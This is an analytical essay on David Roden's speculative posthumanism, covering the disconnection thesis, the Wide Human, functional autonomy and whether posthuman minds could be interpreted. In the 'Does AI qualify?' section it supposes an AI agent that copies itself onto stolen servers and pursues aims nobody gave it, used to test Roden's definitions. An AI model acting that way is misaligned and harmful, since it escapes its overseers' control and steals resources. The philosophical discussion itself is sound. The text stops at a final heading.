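# David Roden's speculative posthumanism and the disconnection thesis

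## David Roden and the claim of speculative posthumanism

Speculative posthumanism is the claim that technology could turn some descendants of present-day humans into beings that are no longer human. The British philosopher David Roden named the position and has defended it since 2010, at greatest length in the book *Posthuman Life: Philosophy at the Edge of the Human* (2014). He uses "descendants" broadly, so the word could cover an artificial intelligence or an uploaded mind as well as a genetically altered child. He examines what such beings could be and how little anyone can work out about them in advance. He does not predict that they will appear or claim that they would make the world better.

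Roden came to posthumanism from deconstruction, the method the French philosopher Jacques Derrida used to try to show that philosophical systems depend on elements they cannot accommodate. According to Roden's *Curriculum Vitae*, he received a doctorate from Cardiff University in 1999 for a thesis on *The Metaphysics of the Deconstructive Text*, and later edited four volumes of writings on Derrida with his supervisor, Christopher Norris. He taught philosophy at the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, from 2002 to 2022, mostly as an associate lecturer. He has also written on the metaphysics of sound and has a blog, Enemy Industry. He first set out his full theory of posthumans in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012), a chapter in a Springer collection about the prospect of an intelligence explosion, and published *Posthuman Life* in 2014.

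Since then he has moved towards fiction, or something between fiction and theory. *Snuff Memories* (2021) is a fragmentary book of erotic horror, with footnotes to David Cronenberg and J. G. Ballard as well as Derrida. The same small press published *Xenoerotics* (2023). The change has a philosophical motive. If nobody can know what posthumans are like before they exist, philosophers can argue only so far about them and must then rely on imagination. The writer Amy Ireland makes this connection in an endorsement on AbeBooks, writing that until the posthuman arrives, "we have literature". Roden had suggested something similar in *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), where he recommends weird fiction for thinking about posthumans because it makes its monsters both inaccessible and intimate. His philosophical claims grew more radical over the same years. In *Disconnection at the Limit*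 (2018) he denied that any theory of agency could cover all possible agents, and a recorded talk from 2023 is titled *The End of Agency*.

### Vinge's singularity and a weaker claim

A 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, originally prompted speculative posthumanism. Vinge argued that a technology for creating minds more intelligent than human ones would end human dominion over the planet. If people can build a mind more intelligent than their own, that mind can build a still more intelligent one, and the process might then speed up without limit. Vinge called the threshold the singularity, and thought it could be reached through machines, altered brains, or brains joined to computers. The technology need only be "extendible", a term Roden takes from the philosopher David Chalmers, meaning that improving the method yields more intelligence. As Chalmers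 points out, ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies.

Vinge offered only an analogy for what happens after the singularity, the rise of humankind. Roden (2010) spells out the implication in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*. A rat cannot grasp number theory or public transport, and humans might be no better able to grasp the thoughts of a post-singularity mind.

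Vinge's forecast assumes that human technical activity could produce forms of life significantly alien to us. Roden's own claim starts from this assumption but leaves out the two things Vinge adds to it, a particular route (recursive self-improvement) and a particular kind of difference (vastly greater intelligence). In 2012 Roden treated it as an open question whether greater-than-human intelligence was possible at all, and his position did not depend on the answer. If Vinge is right, so is Roden, but Roden's claim could still be true if Vinge were wrong about recursive self-improvement, its speed and superintelligence.

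That makes the claim easier to defend, but it still needs some support, and the chapter gives one short argument for it. Natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and nothing seems special about the present period of the Earth's history. It would therefore be odd if nothing comparably new ever arose again, whether from biological causes, technological ones or a mixture. The argument is reasonable, but it supports the expectation that something new will appear eventually, perhaps over millions of years, much more strongly than the idea that it will come from our laboratories.

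### Why "alteration" and not "enhancement"

In the 2012 chapter, Roden states the claim he labels SP as "descendants of current humans could cease to be human" and says this could happen "by virtue of a history of technical alteration". "Could" means that such a history is metaphysically and technically possible. He chooses the word "alteration" most carefully. The 2010 paper uses the same formula but goes on to call the process "an augmentation history". By 2012 he had ruled out "augmentation" and "enhancement" on the grounds that they imply a value judgment.

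Roden contrasts his view with that of the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity. This is a central capacity, such as healthy lifespan, cognition or emotional disposition, that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. A defender can fairly say that this definition is not very value-laden because, as the bioethicist Allen Buchanan points out, enhancing a capacity makes it work more effectively but need not make its owner's life better.

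Roden replies that even this is too restrictive, because some conceivable routes out of humanity do not involve enhancing human capacities. A successor might lose a capacity we regard as central and gain another for which we have no concept. His example is the Borg, the cyborg collective in *Star Trek*. The Borg have great cognitive and technical powers, but these emerge from a network of drones, each of which has lost its personal capacity for reflection and agency. They became posthuman by suppressing the capacities that Bostrom imagines being enhanced.

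The Borg are an imperfect counterexample to Bostrom's definition, which requires only one greatly superior capacity. The collective plainly has one, if we count it as a single being. The drones are a harder case, as is any being whose new abilities have no human counterpart to exceed. The Borg do illustrate that being more capable than us is different from no longer being one of us, and Roden wants to define the latter.

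One objection is that if any alteration counts, a technology that produced feeble, damaged descendants would also produce posthumans. Roden thinks this unlikely, though not impossible, because he also requires a posthuman to be able to function outside the Wide Human, his name for the system of people and the technologies and institutions bound up with them. A badly diminished creature would probably still depend on that system. His later wording further addresses the objection by adding power and agency, which are both absent from the 2012 formula. In *Posthuman Life*, and again in 2018, he claims that there could be "powerful nonhuman agents" that arise through a technological process begun by humans.

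### The difference from transhumanism

Speculative posthumanism is a metaphysical view about what could exist, so someone could accept it fully and still find the prospect horrifying. It differs from transhumanism, the ethical view that people should use technology to improve capacities such as intelligence and empathy. Readers often take Roden for a transhumanist because he writes about technology and the end of the human, which he calls an "egregious mistake".

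The two also differ in how recognisable they expect posthumans to be. The philosopher John Danaher, in a 2015 guide to Roden's terms for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), observes that transhumanists work largely within humanism. They want to use technology to increase what humanists have always valued, such as reason and autonomy. The Kurzweil Library's *How Human Will Posthumans Be?*, a notice of a talk by Roden, reports his complaint that the debate over enhancement "projects a human face onto an empty screen". The complaint also applies to opponents of enhancement, because they too imagine posthumans as versions of us, though degraded ones.

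Roden thinks his claim creates a problem for transhumanists. Their policies might help produce beings that they cannot assess using transhumanist principles, and it would be irresponsible of them to ignore that possibility. He calls this problem the posthuman impasse.

### The critics: humans were always cyborgs

Critical posthumanism, a movement in the humanities, poses a different challenge. It rejects the picture of the human being as a self-contained, autonomous subject. Its adherents take the "post" to mean after humanism, the doctrine, rather than after human beings. N. Katherine Hayles, one of its founding figures, wrote in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that a particular conception of the human was ending, one that had at best fitted the fraction of humanity with the wealth, power and leisure to see themselves as autonomous individuals.

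Hayles's case against a posthuman future, as Roden reconstructs it, begins with technogenesis, the thesis that humans and their technology have formed each other from the start. She calls the thesis "virtually irrefutable". On this view, tools and symbols helped to make human nature, in both body and mind. The philosopher Andy Clark adds an argument that thinking can extend beyond the head. When someone does a long calculation on paper, the written figures serve a function that we would call mental without hesitation if it were carried out inside the head. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should therefore count the writing as part of the thinking. Clark calls people "natural-born cyborgs".

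Clark argues that there was never a pure human nature for technology to leave behind. If minds have always extended into tools, then brain implants and semi-intelligent gadgets are "just one more move in an ancient game", and anyone who appreciates this, he writes, will "cease to believe in any posthuman future". This conclusion matters for Roden because it denies that technology will bring a break with humanity.

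Roden accepts nearly all of the critics' premises. Like them, he rejects the idea of a fixed human essence and thinks that technology shaped human minds. But he thinks they have drawn the wrong conclusion, for two reasons.

One is that they overestimate how much cyborg theory undermines. A person who reasons partly on paper is still reasoning, and we can judge the result by the same standards as before. Humans can also lack a timeless essence and still share a way of thinking that sets them apart from other creatures, perhaps because of their common history with language and tools.

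The other reason, central to the 2010 paper, is that technology can remake a nature it has made. Roden uses the critics' own French sources against them. Derrida held that a sign can always be moved from one context to another, where it means something different. Gilles Deleuze described mixed systems that have no unifying essence and have the potential to function in new ways. If human subjects are effects of systems like these, as critical posthumanists say, they are open to the same kind of transformation.

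Roden is surely right as a matter of logic. A process can be ancient and still produce something unlike what came before. Humans, for example, were new even though natural selection had been running for billions of years before it produced them.

### A medium of thought without language

To show what such a remaking might involve, Roden picks a feature that does seem to distinguish humans. People explain one another in terms of propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content a sentence can state, such as believing that snow is white or wanting to vote for a certain candidate. Several thinkers hold that such states depend on public language. Donald Davidson argues for this most directly, starting from the claim that to have a belief, one must understand that one could be mistaken. This requires being able to compare one's own beliefs with other people's, and the comparison needs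 a common medium. Language provides it because a speaker can put one sentence inside another, as in "John believes that Lima is the capital of Peru".

Roden imagines people thinking together in a shared virtual reality instead of in language, and he borrows the details from the computer scientist Brian MacLennan. Language consists of distinct symbols, so a handwritten mark either is an "a" or is not, however badly it is written. MacLennan's continuous systems have no such alphabet, and any variation, however small, can change the meaning. MacLennan argues that these systems could still have counterparts of grammar and could represent operations on their own images, which would let their users reflect on their thinking. If such a medium made language unnecessary, the cultural conditions for propositional attitudes would disappear, and so would the attitudes.

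In Roden's scenario, beliefs and desires are real and technology abolishes them, whereas Paul and Patricia Churchland suggested that they may never have existed outside a mistaken theory. It might be impossible to translate the new thinkers' thoughts into anything we could say. They would also have become what they are by giving up one central capacity and acquiring another, so "alteration" describes the case much better than "enhancement" does.

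Roden concedes that the story rests on disputed positions in cognitive science, anthropology and the theory of computation, and that these may well be wrong. If beliefs do not need public language, losing language would not remove them. The scenario also requires the new medium to replace language rather than supplement it, and Roden gives no reason to expect that. Writing, musical notation and film all gave people new media to think in, but people kept talking. He also leaves open whether the users would be posthuman, which would depend on what political and personal dealings they could still have with everyone outside the workspace. But he needs the example only to be coherent, since Clark concluded that there is no posthuman future to believe in.

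Critical posthumanists have themselves grown warier of the premise that Roden exploited. Stefan Herbrechter, in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), still defines the movement as a critique of humanism that does not aim to replace humans, and he classes talk of technology superseding us as transhumanism. This leaves no place for Roden, who describes a successor without recommending one. Herbrechter does grant that AI or biotechnology could develop a "life" of its own, and he attributes the danger to the people and corporations who want that to happen. He also thinks that posthumanism "scores a bit of an own goal" by embracing technogenesis too uncritically, because transhumanists can reply that a species which was always technological has no reason to resist becoming more so.

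His remedy is to stress mediation instead. On this view, tools, language and writing matter more because they stand between a self and a world than because they are technology. This may help against the transhumanists, but it does little against Roden's example, because a shared workspace that replaced language would be a change of medium.

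## What would make something posthuman: the disconnection thesis

Whether the users of MacLennan's workspace would still be human depends partly on what "human" means. Roden uses the word in a narrow sense for members of the species *Homo sapiens* and in a wide sense for any part of the Wide Human, the system that people form with their technologies and institutions. A being becomes posthuman by leaving this system.

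### The Wide Human and its descendants

In the 2012 chapter, Roden gives two reasons for starting from the system rather than the species. One is that some posthumans, such as AIs, might have no biological parents. The other is technogenesis, the thesis he shares with Hayles. His example is dairy farming, which he dates to about 10,000 BC. It favoured people whose genes let them digest milk as adults, so the first herders changed their descendants' bodies without intending to. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon makes a similar proposal about language, that once early humans were using symbols, those whose brains learned them easily had an advantage.

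Technology now depends on people too. A financial market, for example, needs them much as an animal needs its vital organs. Roden counts something as a "wide human" if it depends on the Wide Human to keep functioning and contributes to it in some way. People, pet pigs, mobile phones and toothbrushes all qualify.

He then needs an equally broad notion of descent. He defines "wide descent" recursively, which means that he says where a line of descendants starts and how it continues. Something is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process, and the cause of that process is either

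- a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or both, or
- a wide human descendant.

If a laboratory builds an AI, the AI is a descendant under the first clause. If that AI designs another, the new one is a descendant under the second clause, and so is each later generation designed by the one before it, even if no person is involved.

This is very loose, since exhaust fumes and landfill sites also result from technical processes that people cause. Roden (2011), in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an early abstract of the chapter, had asked for a "replicative or productive process", which is hardly stricter. The looseness does little harm, though, because descent only supplies the candidates. The disconnection thesis then picks out the posthumans among them. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it

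- has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- is a wide descendant of such a being.

Taken literally, the last clause would make a posthuman's offspring posthuman even if they returned to live among people and depended on them. *Posthuman Life* avoids this result by adding the words "outside WH", according to the definition quoted in *The King of Weird Futures*, an online review.

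Roden thinks that no disconnection has happened yet. The change from hunting and gathering to settled life was a revolution, but it took place within the Wide Human. No part of the system has become able, through technical change, to function and reproduce outside it.

### Wholes with removable parts

Roden describes the Wide Human as an "assemblage", a term he takes from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda, because parts can leave only a whole that allows them to separate. An assemblage has powers that none of its parts has alone, but each part could exist separately, even one that the whole cannot do without. Parts can also gain new abilities by joining something else. Nemura (2023) recounts an example from Roden's book in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese article on Roden's ethics. A virus is an inert package of RNA or DNA outside a cell, and it becomes active only when it couples with a cell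 whose machinery it can use.

Assemblages belong to what DeLanda calls a "flat ontology", in which everything that exists is a particular individual. Individuals differ in size and duration, but none has a higher kind of existence than the others, and no essences above them give them their form. DeLanda sides with philosophers of biology who treat even a species as an individual. On this view, *Homo sapiens* is one large, scattered thing with a beginning and probably an end, and each person is a part of it. Roden treats the Wide Human in the same way. A being is human in the wide sense if it is part of the Wide Human, and its internal characteristics do not settle whether it is.

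Nemura also stresses that Roden sees disconnection as an event between assemblages, which can change everyone involved. People who encountered posthumans might themselves become something nobody had foreseen.

### Why Roden does without a human essence

On a simpler account, a being would become posthuman by losing a property that all humans must have. Such a property would be part of a human essence.

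A human essence would be useful to opponents of enhancement. Malík (2022) points out in *Wrestling with the Posthuman* that bioconservatives such as Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass share the transhumanists' picture of the human being as autonomous and therefore valuable, but expect technology to do harm. If autonomy were essential to being human, they could judge some posthumans without knowing anything else about them. Roden calls this the "apophatic method", after the theologians who thought God could be described only by saying what he is not. If every human is necessarily a person who can deliberate and act on the result, one way to become posthuman would be to stop being a person. This would involve a loss if persons are the source of moral value, as the political philosopher John Rawls held.

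Under Roden's definition, we can't infer which capacities a being has lost or kept from the fact that it has left the Wide Human. Some posthumans might deliberate better than we do.

He also argues that essences probably do not exist, because our best explanations of how organisms, technologies and societies arose do not mention them. Natural selection, for example, works on differences between particular organisms and needs no ideal form of the species. This is convincing for species but less so for science in general, because chemists explain how gold behaves by its atomic number, which all gold shares. This weakness does not undermine his thesis, which is compatible with a human essence but makes no use of one. Roden remarked in 2018 that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is.

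Other critics argue conversely that if there is no human essence, there can be no posthumans, since there would be no essence for them to lack. Roden replies that things can differ in important ways without differing in essence. Kasper Raus finds this reply convincing in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, which Routledge quotes in its publicity for the book.

I doubt that it deprives the bioconservatives of as much as Roden suggests, however.

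If the ability to deliberate is valuable, losing it is bad whether or not every human necessarily has it. A critic of a particular technology, such as one that turned people into Borg drones, can object to what it destroys without mentioning essences. But the critic can no longer argue that all posthumans must be worse off in some respect simply because they are posthuman.

### Agar's test by reproduction

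According to Roden, the bioethicist Nicholas Agar also avoids appealing to essences. Agar borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's concept of a species as a population reproductively isolated from others. On this view, posthumans would exist if and only if radical enhancement had created a barrier to reproduction between the enhanced people and everyone else.

Roden objects that this test suits the evolutionary past better than a technological future. Laboratories can already move genes between species, and if that became as routine as sexual reproduction, reproductive barriers would matter much less. The test also does not apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually, including AI. Roden thinks a flat ontology does not support the priority Agar gives to natural boundaries over artificial ones.

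He does keep the idea of a barrier. Language might separate humans from other creatures as incompatible sexual organs separate species, by keeping out those who cannot take part. If the workspace users lost the ability to think in propositional attitudes, they and ordinary people might be unable to join in each other's societies. The workspace users would then "bud off" from the Wide Human as a new species does from an old one.

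### Why only agents can disconnect

In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden stipulates that only agents can disconnect. Without this condition, the definition has the absurd consequence that a phone in a drawer seems to have left the Wide Human, because it no longer contributes anything to it. The condition excludes ruins, hulks and discarded phones because they do not begin to act for themselves once people stop using them.

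Roden has to say what an agent is without assuming that all agents resemble humans. His answer in *Posthuman Life* is functional autonomy, roughly a system's capacity to use its surroundings to keep itself going while becoming useful to other things. As Nemura explains the account, a function is a process that the system needs in order to exist and that also depends on the system. Photosynthesis is a function of a plant, but the nuclear reactions in the sun are not, because they would carry on without the plant. Whatever a function requires is a value for it, so sunlight is a value for photosynthesis even though plants want nothing. An autonomous system secures such values and also gains functions by producing things that other systems need.

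Functional autonomy has no psychological requirements, so an agent can have it without having beliefs, thinking of itself as a self or being a person in Locke's or Kant's sense. It also comes in degrees. Roden's examples are arthritis, which reduces it by restricting movement, and learning a skill, which increases it.

Raus objects that Roden should have said more about how agency differs from moral agency, since posthumans could be agents without being moral agents. Roden's definition already allows for this, because a posthuman has to maintain itself outside the Wide Human, and it could do so with no grasp of right and wrong.

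Raus has a stronger objection to how Roden describes morality. Roden's book uses a rationalist picture in which autonomous beings reflect on the desires and principles that ought to move them. Posthumans who reflected better might then count as more moral. Raus thinks this view neglects motivation and emotion. Value neutrality lets Roden admit posthumans who are not moral agents, but it does not answer the objection because it leaves open what a moral agent is and how to live alongside a powerful being that is not one.

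### A feral pig and an enhanced person

A toothbrush is an easy case because it belongs to the Wide Human while in use and is never an agent. Animals are harder. Roden calls posthumans "feral technological entities", so a feral animal is a good test, though he does not work through one.

Suppose that a pig escapes from a farm and breeds in the woods. It is an agent, and it was a wide human until it left. But it got out through a gap in the fence and survives on abilities that wild boar already had. Technical alteration does not explain its independence, so it is not posthuman. Now suppose that engineers had given the pig a gene for withstanding extreme cold, and that this gene let its descendants spread across the Arctic. Those descendants seem to meet every condition in the 2012 definition.

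Few people would call them posthuman. Roden could exclude them on the grounds that his later wording refers to "powerful" agents, or that disconnection, in Nemura's account of the book, involves very high functional autonomy. Either answer requires a threshold of power or autonomy between a pig and a posthuman, and Roden does not say where it lies.

Conversely, an enhanced person who stays in society, and still works, buys food and votes, remains human in the wide sense on Roden's definition, even if their memory and intelligence far exceed any present human's. Bostrom would call this person posthuman. *The King of Weird Futures* calls Roden's position puzzling. Isolation made animals on the Galápagos diverge from their relatives, but technology now develops quickly and all over the world at once. The review therefore argues that the strangest changes are likely to come from within the Wide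 Human, where the resources are.

This is plausible as a forecast, and Roden has little reason to deny it, since he is defining separation, not strangeness. But it shows that the two need not occur together. Vinge worried about minds we could not understand, and such a mind might run much of the human economy from inside the Wide Human without ever becoming posthuman in Roden's sense.

### Does AI qualify?

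In 2012 Roden said that AI did not qualify as posthuman, because people had to build and maintain it and other human artefacts had to power it. AI models still need electricity and still run on chips in data centres that people supply and repair. An AI that wrote all the software for its successor would still need those chips.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) offers another reason for doubt, arguing that current AI runs on static hardware and is not "autopoietic", meaning it does not continually produce its own boundary as a living cell does. The paper is about consciousness and defends a form of idealism, but one can accept its description of the hardware without accepting the idealism. It also treats this as a limitation of present systems that a future machine might overcome.

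Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems are genuine agents, partly because they operate within "pre-programmed objectives". That phrase poorly describes AI agents whose behaviour comes largely from training and which work on whatever task a user gives them. Roden also does not require agents to choose their own goals or produce their own boundary. An AI agent that earned money and spent it on renting servers would arguably be maintaining itself by being useful to others, which is one of the ways his autonomous systems gain functions. Like an employed person, it would be an agent within the Wide Human.

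Roden's formulations give conflicting answers if the agent copies itself onto stolen servers, works for nobody and pursues aims that nobody gave it. If disconnection requires the ability to function outside the human network, the agent has not disconnected, because it needs the electricity supply. But a wide human is supposed to both depend on the system and contribute to it, and this agent contributes nothing. By 2018 Roden held that a robot is a wide human as long as it depends on its "human-related functions" to exist. The stolen servers keep running whether or not the agent is useful to people, so on that test it has disconnected. The rule that excluded discarded phones does not help, since the AI is an agent. The case matters in practice because an AI could do a great deal of damage while still needing the power grid.

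### How much independence is enough?

A better test than complete independence would be whether candidate posthumans could carry on and reproduce if the Wide Human vanished. Complete independence cannot be the standard, since humans themselves rely on plants and bacteria. The better test fits Roden's description of independent functioning and replication, and it explains why he excluded AI in 2012.

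It does not fit his treatment of the workspace users. He says that they might bud off because they could no longer take part in human society, but he does not ask who grows their food or generates the power for their virtual reality. If ordinary people do, the users are in the same position as the AI. Roden seems to use two standards, one about material support and one about social life. The comparison with species supports the social standard, because a new species can live in the same habitat as its parent species and eat the same food.

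Roden allows for disconnection by degrees. Some of the workspace users might keep a limited ability to talk to ordinary people, and the separation could take many lifetimes. Vague boundaries need not worry him much, since biologists also cannot say exactly when one species became two. But allowing for degrees does not settle how to weigh a being that is socially separate but materially dependent against one that is socially integrated but materially independent.

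The thesis is also ambiguous about whether a being must leave the human system to become posthuman. The formal definition requires it to have "ceased to belong", but elsewhere in the chapter Roden says that a disconnection needs only some part of the system to become capable of an independent career. An enhanced person who could live and reproduce without human society but chose to stay would be human by the formal definition and posthuman by the looser one. Roden did not settle the matter later, and by 2018 he had concluded, for reasons to do with the concept of agency, that the thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred.

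## Whether posthuman minds could be understood

The disconnection thesis leaves open what posthumans would be like, except that they would be agents. That exception could matter a great deal. If all agents must share certain features, people can work out part of what posthumans would be like before any exist. Roden calls this view bounded posthumanism, and in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017) he states it as an argument:

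1. All agents satisfy certain constraints on thought and action.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these constraints apply to all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents, so they can make this inference.
4. Posthumans would be agents.
5. Humans can therefore correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy the constraints.

Daryl Wennemann holds such a view in *Posthuman Personhood* (2013). He takes from Kant the idea that agents must be able to justify their actions by reasons and shared norms. Posthumans would then be social and probably linguistic beings, however strange their bodies. Roden defends unbounded posthumanism, the view that we know of no such limits. On this view, we could learn what posthumans are like only by making some or becoming posthuman ourselves. Roden needs to show only that nobody has ruled out radically alien minds, not that they are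 possible.

### Why every mind might be open to interpretation

Davidson comes closest to ruling out minds that could not be understood. Besides arguing that beliefs depend on language, he asked how an interpreter with no dictionary could understand speakers of an unknown language. The interpreter has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time. Davidson thought this was possible only on a "principle of charity", the assumption that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, a paper on his account of belief, he regarded beliefs as "constructs" of our theories of interpretation. He did not think they were objects stored in the speakers' heads for the interpreter to uncover. If beliefs are such constructs, a creature that no interpreter could ever make sense of has no beliefs.

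Jerry Fodor questioned this in a London Review of Books review of Davidson's essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. He argues that a creature could use a language solely to evaluate its own inferences, and that it is not obvious that an outsider would have to be able to learn that language. If he is right, a posthuman could think in sentences that we could not understand.

The American philosopher Robert Brandom ties minds even more closely to society. He starts from a gap in Daniel Dennett's view that anything has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does. A frog catching flies and a robot running a maze both pass this test. Brandom points out that attributing a belief is itself a thought, so a theory of minds must also explain whoever attributes it. If every creature's thoughts depended on some other interpreter, there would be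 no thoughts.

Brandom concludes that some beings have thoughts in their own right because they hold one another to norms. A speaker who makes an assertion takes on commitments and gains entitlements, and listeners keep score of both. Someone who sees a masked figure climbing a skyscraper may be entitled to say that Spiderman is climbing it, but not that Peter Parker is, unless they know the two are the same person. Understanding people means keeping track of what follows from their claims, given what else they accept. A parrot can respond to red things by squawking "red", but it does not take part in this practice. On this view, posthumans with thoughts of their own would have to take part, and we could in principle learn to track their commitments and entitlements.

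Reza Negarestani and Ray Brassier use these ideas to argue for a future that is inhuman but still rational. Both draw on Wilfrid Sellars, who described people as living in a "space of reasons" where they justify what they say and do. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani (2014) proposes to keep revising what it means to be human while "preserving certain invariances". We could give up our bodies and our picture of ourselves, but not reasoning in a shared language. Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, names Sellars, Brandom and Hegel as the main influences on Negarestani's later book, *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). The book follows a toy AI called Kanzi, which becomes self-aware by learning language among adult guardians, according to a review in Triple Ampersand (2019). Brassier removes even the conscious self, since he thinks a suitable mechanism is enough for acknowledging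 a rule. This allows for very strange intelligences, but we could argue with all of them.

### What introspection leaves dark

Other philosophers look for the common features of minds in experience. Phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought reflection could reveal structures that any experience of a world must have. Roden's main example is time. We seem to experience it as a flow into an open future, and many philosophers have held that nobody could experience objects without experiencing time this way.

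Roden replies that some experience is "dark", meaning that having it does not by itself enable a subject to describe or understand it. For example, a person can see that two very similar reds differ but be unable to remember a minute later which was which. Roden thinks our experience of time is dark too. Its flow seems continuous, but to know that it is, we would have to examine it at ever finer grains, which our attention and memory can't do. If the flow has the structure we need to experience a world, that structure eludes us "much as the fine structure of matter does". We therefore can't tell by reflection whether other minds must have it.

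A phenomenologist could answer that fine detail does not matter. To hear a melody, for example, one has to retain the notes that have just passed, whether time flows smoothly or in tiny steps. This seems true of any being that hears melodies, but it follows from what a melody is and depends little on introspection. It also does not show that every agent must have such experiences. Roden's reply works against philosophers who rely on introspection, but Davidson and Brandom do not rely on it, so he needs another argument against them.

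### Norms and the missing interpreter

Roden asks what, on Brandom's account, makes it true that a community follows one norm and not another. Brandom thinks norms must somehow be implicit in behaviour, because if they existed apart from what people do, it would be hard to explain how evolved animals came to know about them.

Regular behaviour is not enough, for a reason Brandom takes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke called "quus":

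- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of a person's answers to sums. Brandom also denies that we can pick out the right one from how the person is disposed to answer other sums, because people can be disposed to make mistakes, and a norm has to be something they can violate.

So Brandom appeals to sanctions. A ticket collector who lets in people with tickets and keeps others out treats the ticket as giving permission, even if nobody has ever stated a rule. Roden, following Dennett and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, replies that the same problem comes back. Opening the door to someone with a ticket fits the rule that ticket holders may enter, but it also fits a rule that admits only ticket holders born within five miles, or one that admits nobody and that the collector has just broken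 by mistake. The ambiguity would disappear if the collector judged that this person was entitled to enter. But a judgement is already a thought, and Brandom was trying to explain where thoughts come from.

Brandom could say instead that a community follows whatever norms a competent interpreter would find in its behaviour. This brings him back to something like Davidson's position and leaves the interpreter unexplained. Roden calls the resulting theory "unilluminating" because it relies on our own ways of reading minds and does not explain what all interpreters must have in common, but he does not think it is false. He makes the same complaint about Brassier in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* (2019).

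A Davidsonian could accept the circle and relate belief and interpretation without reducing either to something simpler, as geometry does with points and lines. The circle is a problem mainly for naturalists who want to know how thinking animals developed from unthinking ones. Brandom accepts that he must explain this. It is less clear whether Davidson must, since Hutto and Satne (2017), in *Demystifying Davidson*, find naturalist strands in his work alongside ideas that some readers think conflict with naturalism.

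But the circle does little to support bounded posthumanism, because the claim that every mind is interpretable leaves open who the interpreter is. If the interpreter has to be something like us, the claim assumes what it was supposed to prove. If any interpreter will do, posthumans might be interpretable only to one another.

The blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) offers a different defence of Brandom. Regularities, dispositions and sanctions each rule out some unintended norms. Together they may leave a norm determinate enough to support talk of beliefs, though never fully determinate. Judges work with law that is similarly indeterminate. Precedent constrains them, but they still have to decide what the law requires in a new case, and their decisions make its content more definite.

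This explains well how a community could acquire norms gradually, but it does not show that only members of such a community can think. Brandom's argument against Dennett has the same limit. It shows at most that some beings must have thoughts in their own right, not that all such beings belong to communities of speakers. Roden says his conclusion is fatal to Negarestani's and Brassier's projects. It does undermine their claim that every serious intelligence must reason in a public language, but they can still recommend that ours should.

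### Agents that can rebuild themselves

Roden's most developed example of an alien mind is the hyperplastic agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its ability to make further changes. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), he imagines one that associates the taste of milk with unpleasant memories. A human might need hours of therapy to break the association, but the hyperplastic agent finds the relevant pathways in its brain, or its equivalent of a brain, and disconnects them.

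He argues that such an agent would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, and he takes his main premises from Davidson:

1. Every mental event is also a physical event, so the agent can alter any of its mental states by altering itself physically.
2. No strict laws connect physical states with beliefs and desires. We attribute beliefs by trying to make sense of everything a person says and does, and we can always revise one attribution in the light of the rest. Physics has no such requirement.
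3. The agent therefore cannot deduce from a planned physical change what it will believe or want afterwards.
4. Past experience will not help much. Rough generalisations work for creatures like us because our basic design stays fairly constant, but the agent's design does not.
5. To plan changes to itself, the agent has to state its aims in terms that let it predict whether a change will achieve them.
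6. It therefore cannot state its aims in terms of beliefs and desires.

Such an agent could not even assume that it would keep a belief until it met contrary evidence, because its next alteration might delete the belief. It would have the same trouble predicting other hyperplastic agents. Roden infers that humans could not interpret them either, since applying the principle of charity means attributing sensible beliefs and desires to an agent. In 2015 he called these agents "radically uninterpretable". In his 2017 paper he is more careful and allows that something other than a language-using creature might interpret them.

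The fourth premise is the weakest. Davidson denied only that strict laws link mental and physical events, and doctors use loose ones whenever they give an anaesthetic. An agent that can change any part of itself could make one small alteration, observe the effect and undo it if the result was bad. The alteration might leave the agent unwilling to undo it, so the agent could arrange beforehand for the reversal to happen automatically.

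The agent could also try the alteration on a copy of itself first. Roden assumes that an agent's mental life depends on its physical state, even though nobody can infer one from the other. An exact copy that underwent the same change in the same circumstances should therefore end up in much the same state of mind, and the agent could learn about that state by questioning the copy, without needing psychological laws. A short trial could miss slow effects, however, and the copy might go on altering itself. Davidson also thought that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's history, which a new copy would lack. These problems make the agent's predictions unreliable, but Roden's argument succeeds only if the predictions are worthless.

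The agent in his own example needs some of this knowledge. To disconnect the right pathways, it must know which ones go with its memories of milk.

It also does not follow that humans could never understand a hyperplastic agent. If it did not alter itself for a year, it might be as easy to interpret during that year as anyone else. People can change suddenly too, after a stroke for instance, and we still understand each other well enough by assuming that such changes are rare. How well humans could understand the agent depends largely on how often and how drastically it alters itself, which the definition does not specify.

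Roden does not present the example as a proof. In 2018 he described it as "salutary not demonstrative", called hyperplasticity "an ideal limit", and said that significant degrees of it might not be possible in worlds like ours. He also assumes that Davidson is right about psychological laws, though he acknowledges that reductionists have replies. The example still makes it plausible that concepts like belief and desire are useful to us partly because we change slowly. They would probably be less useful to a being that changed much faster.

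### Would a self-improving AI keep its goals?

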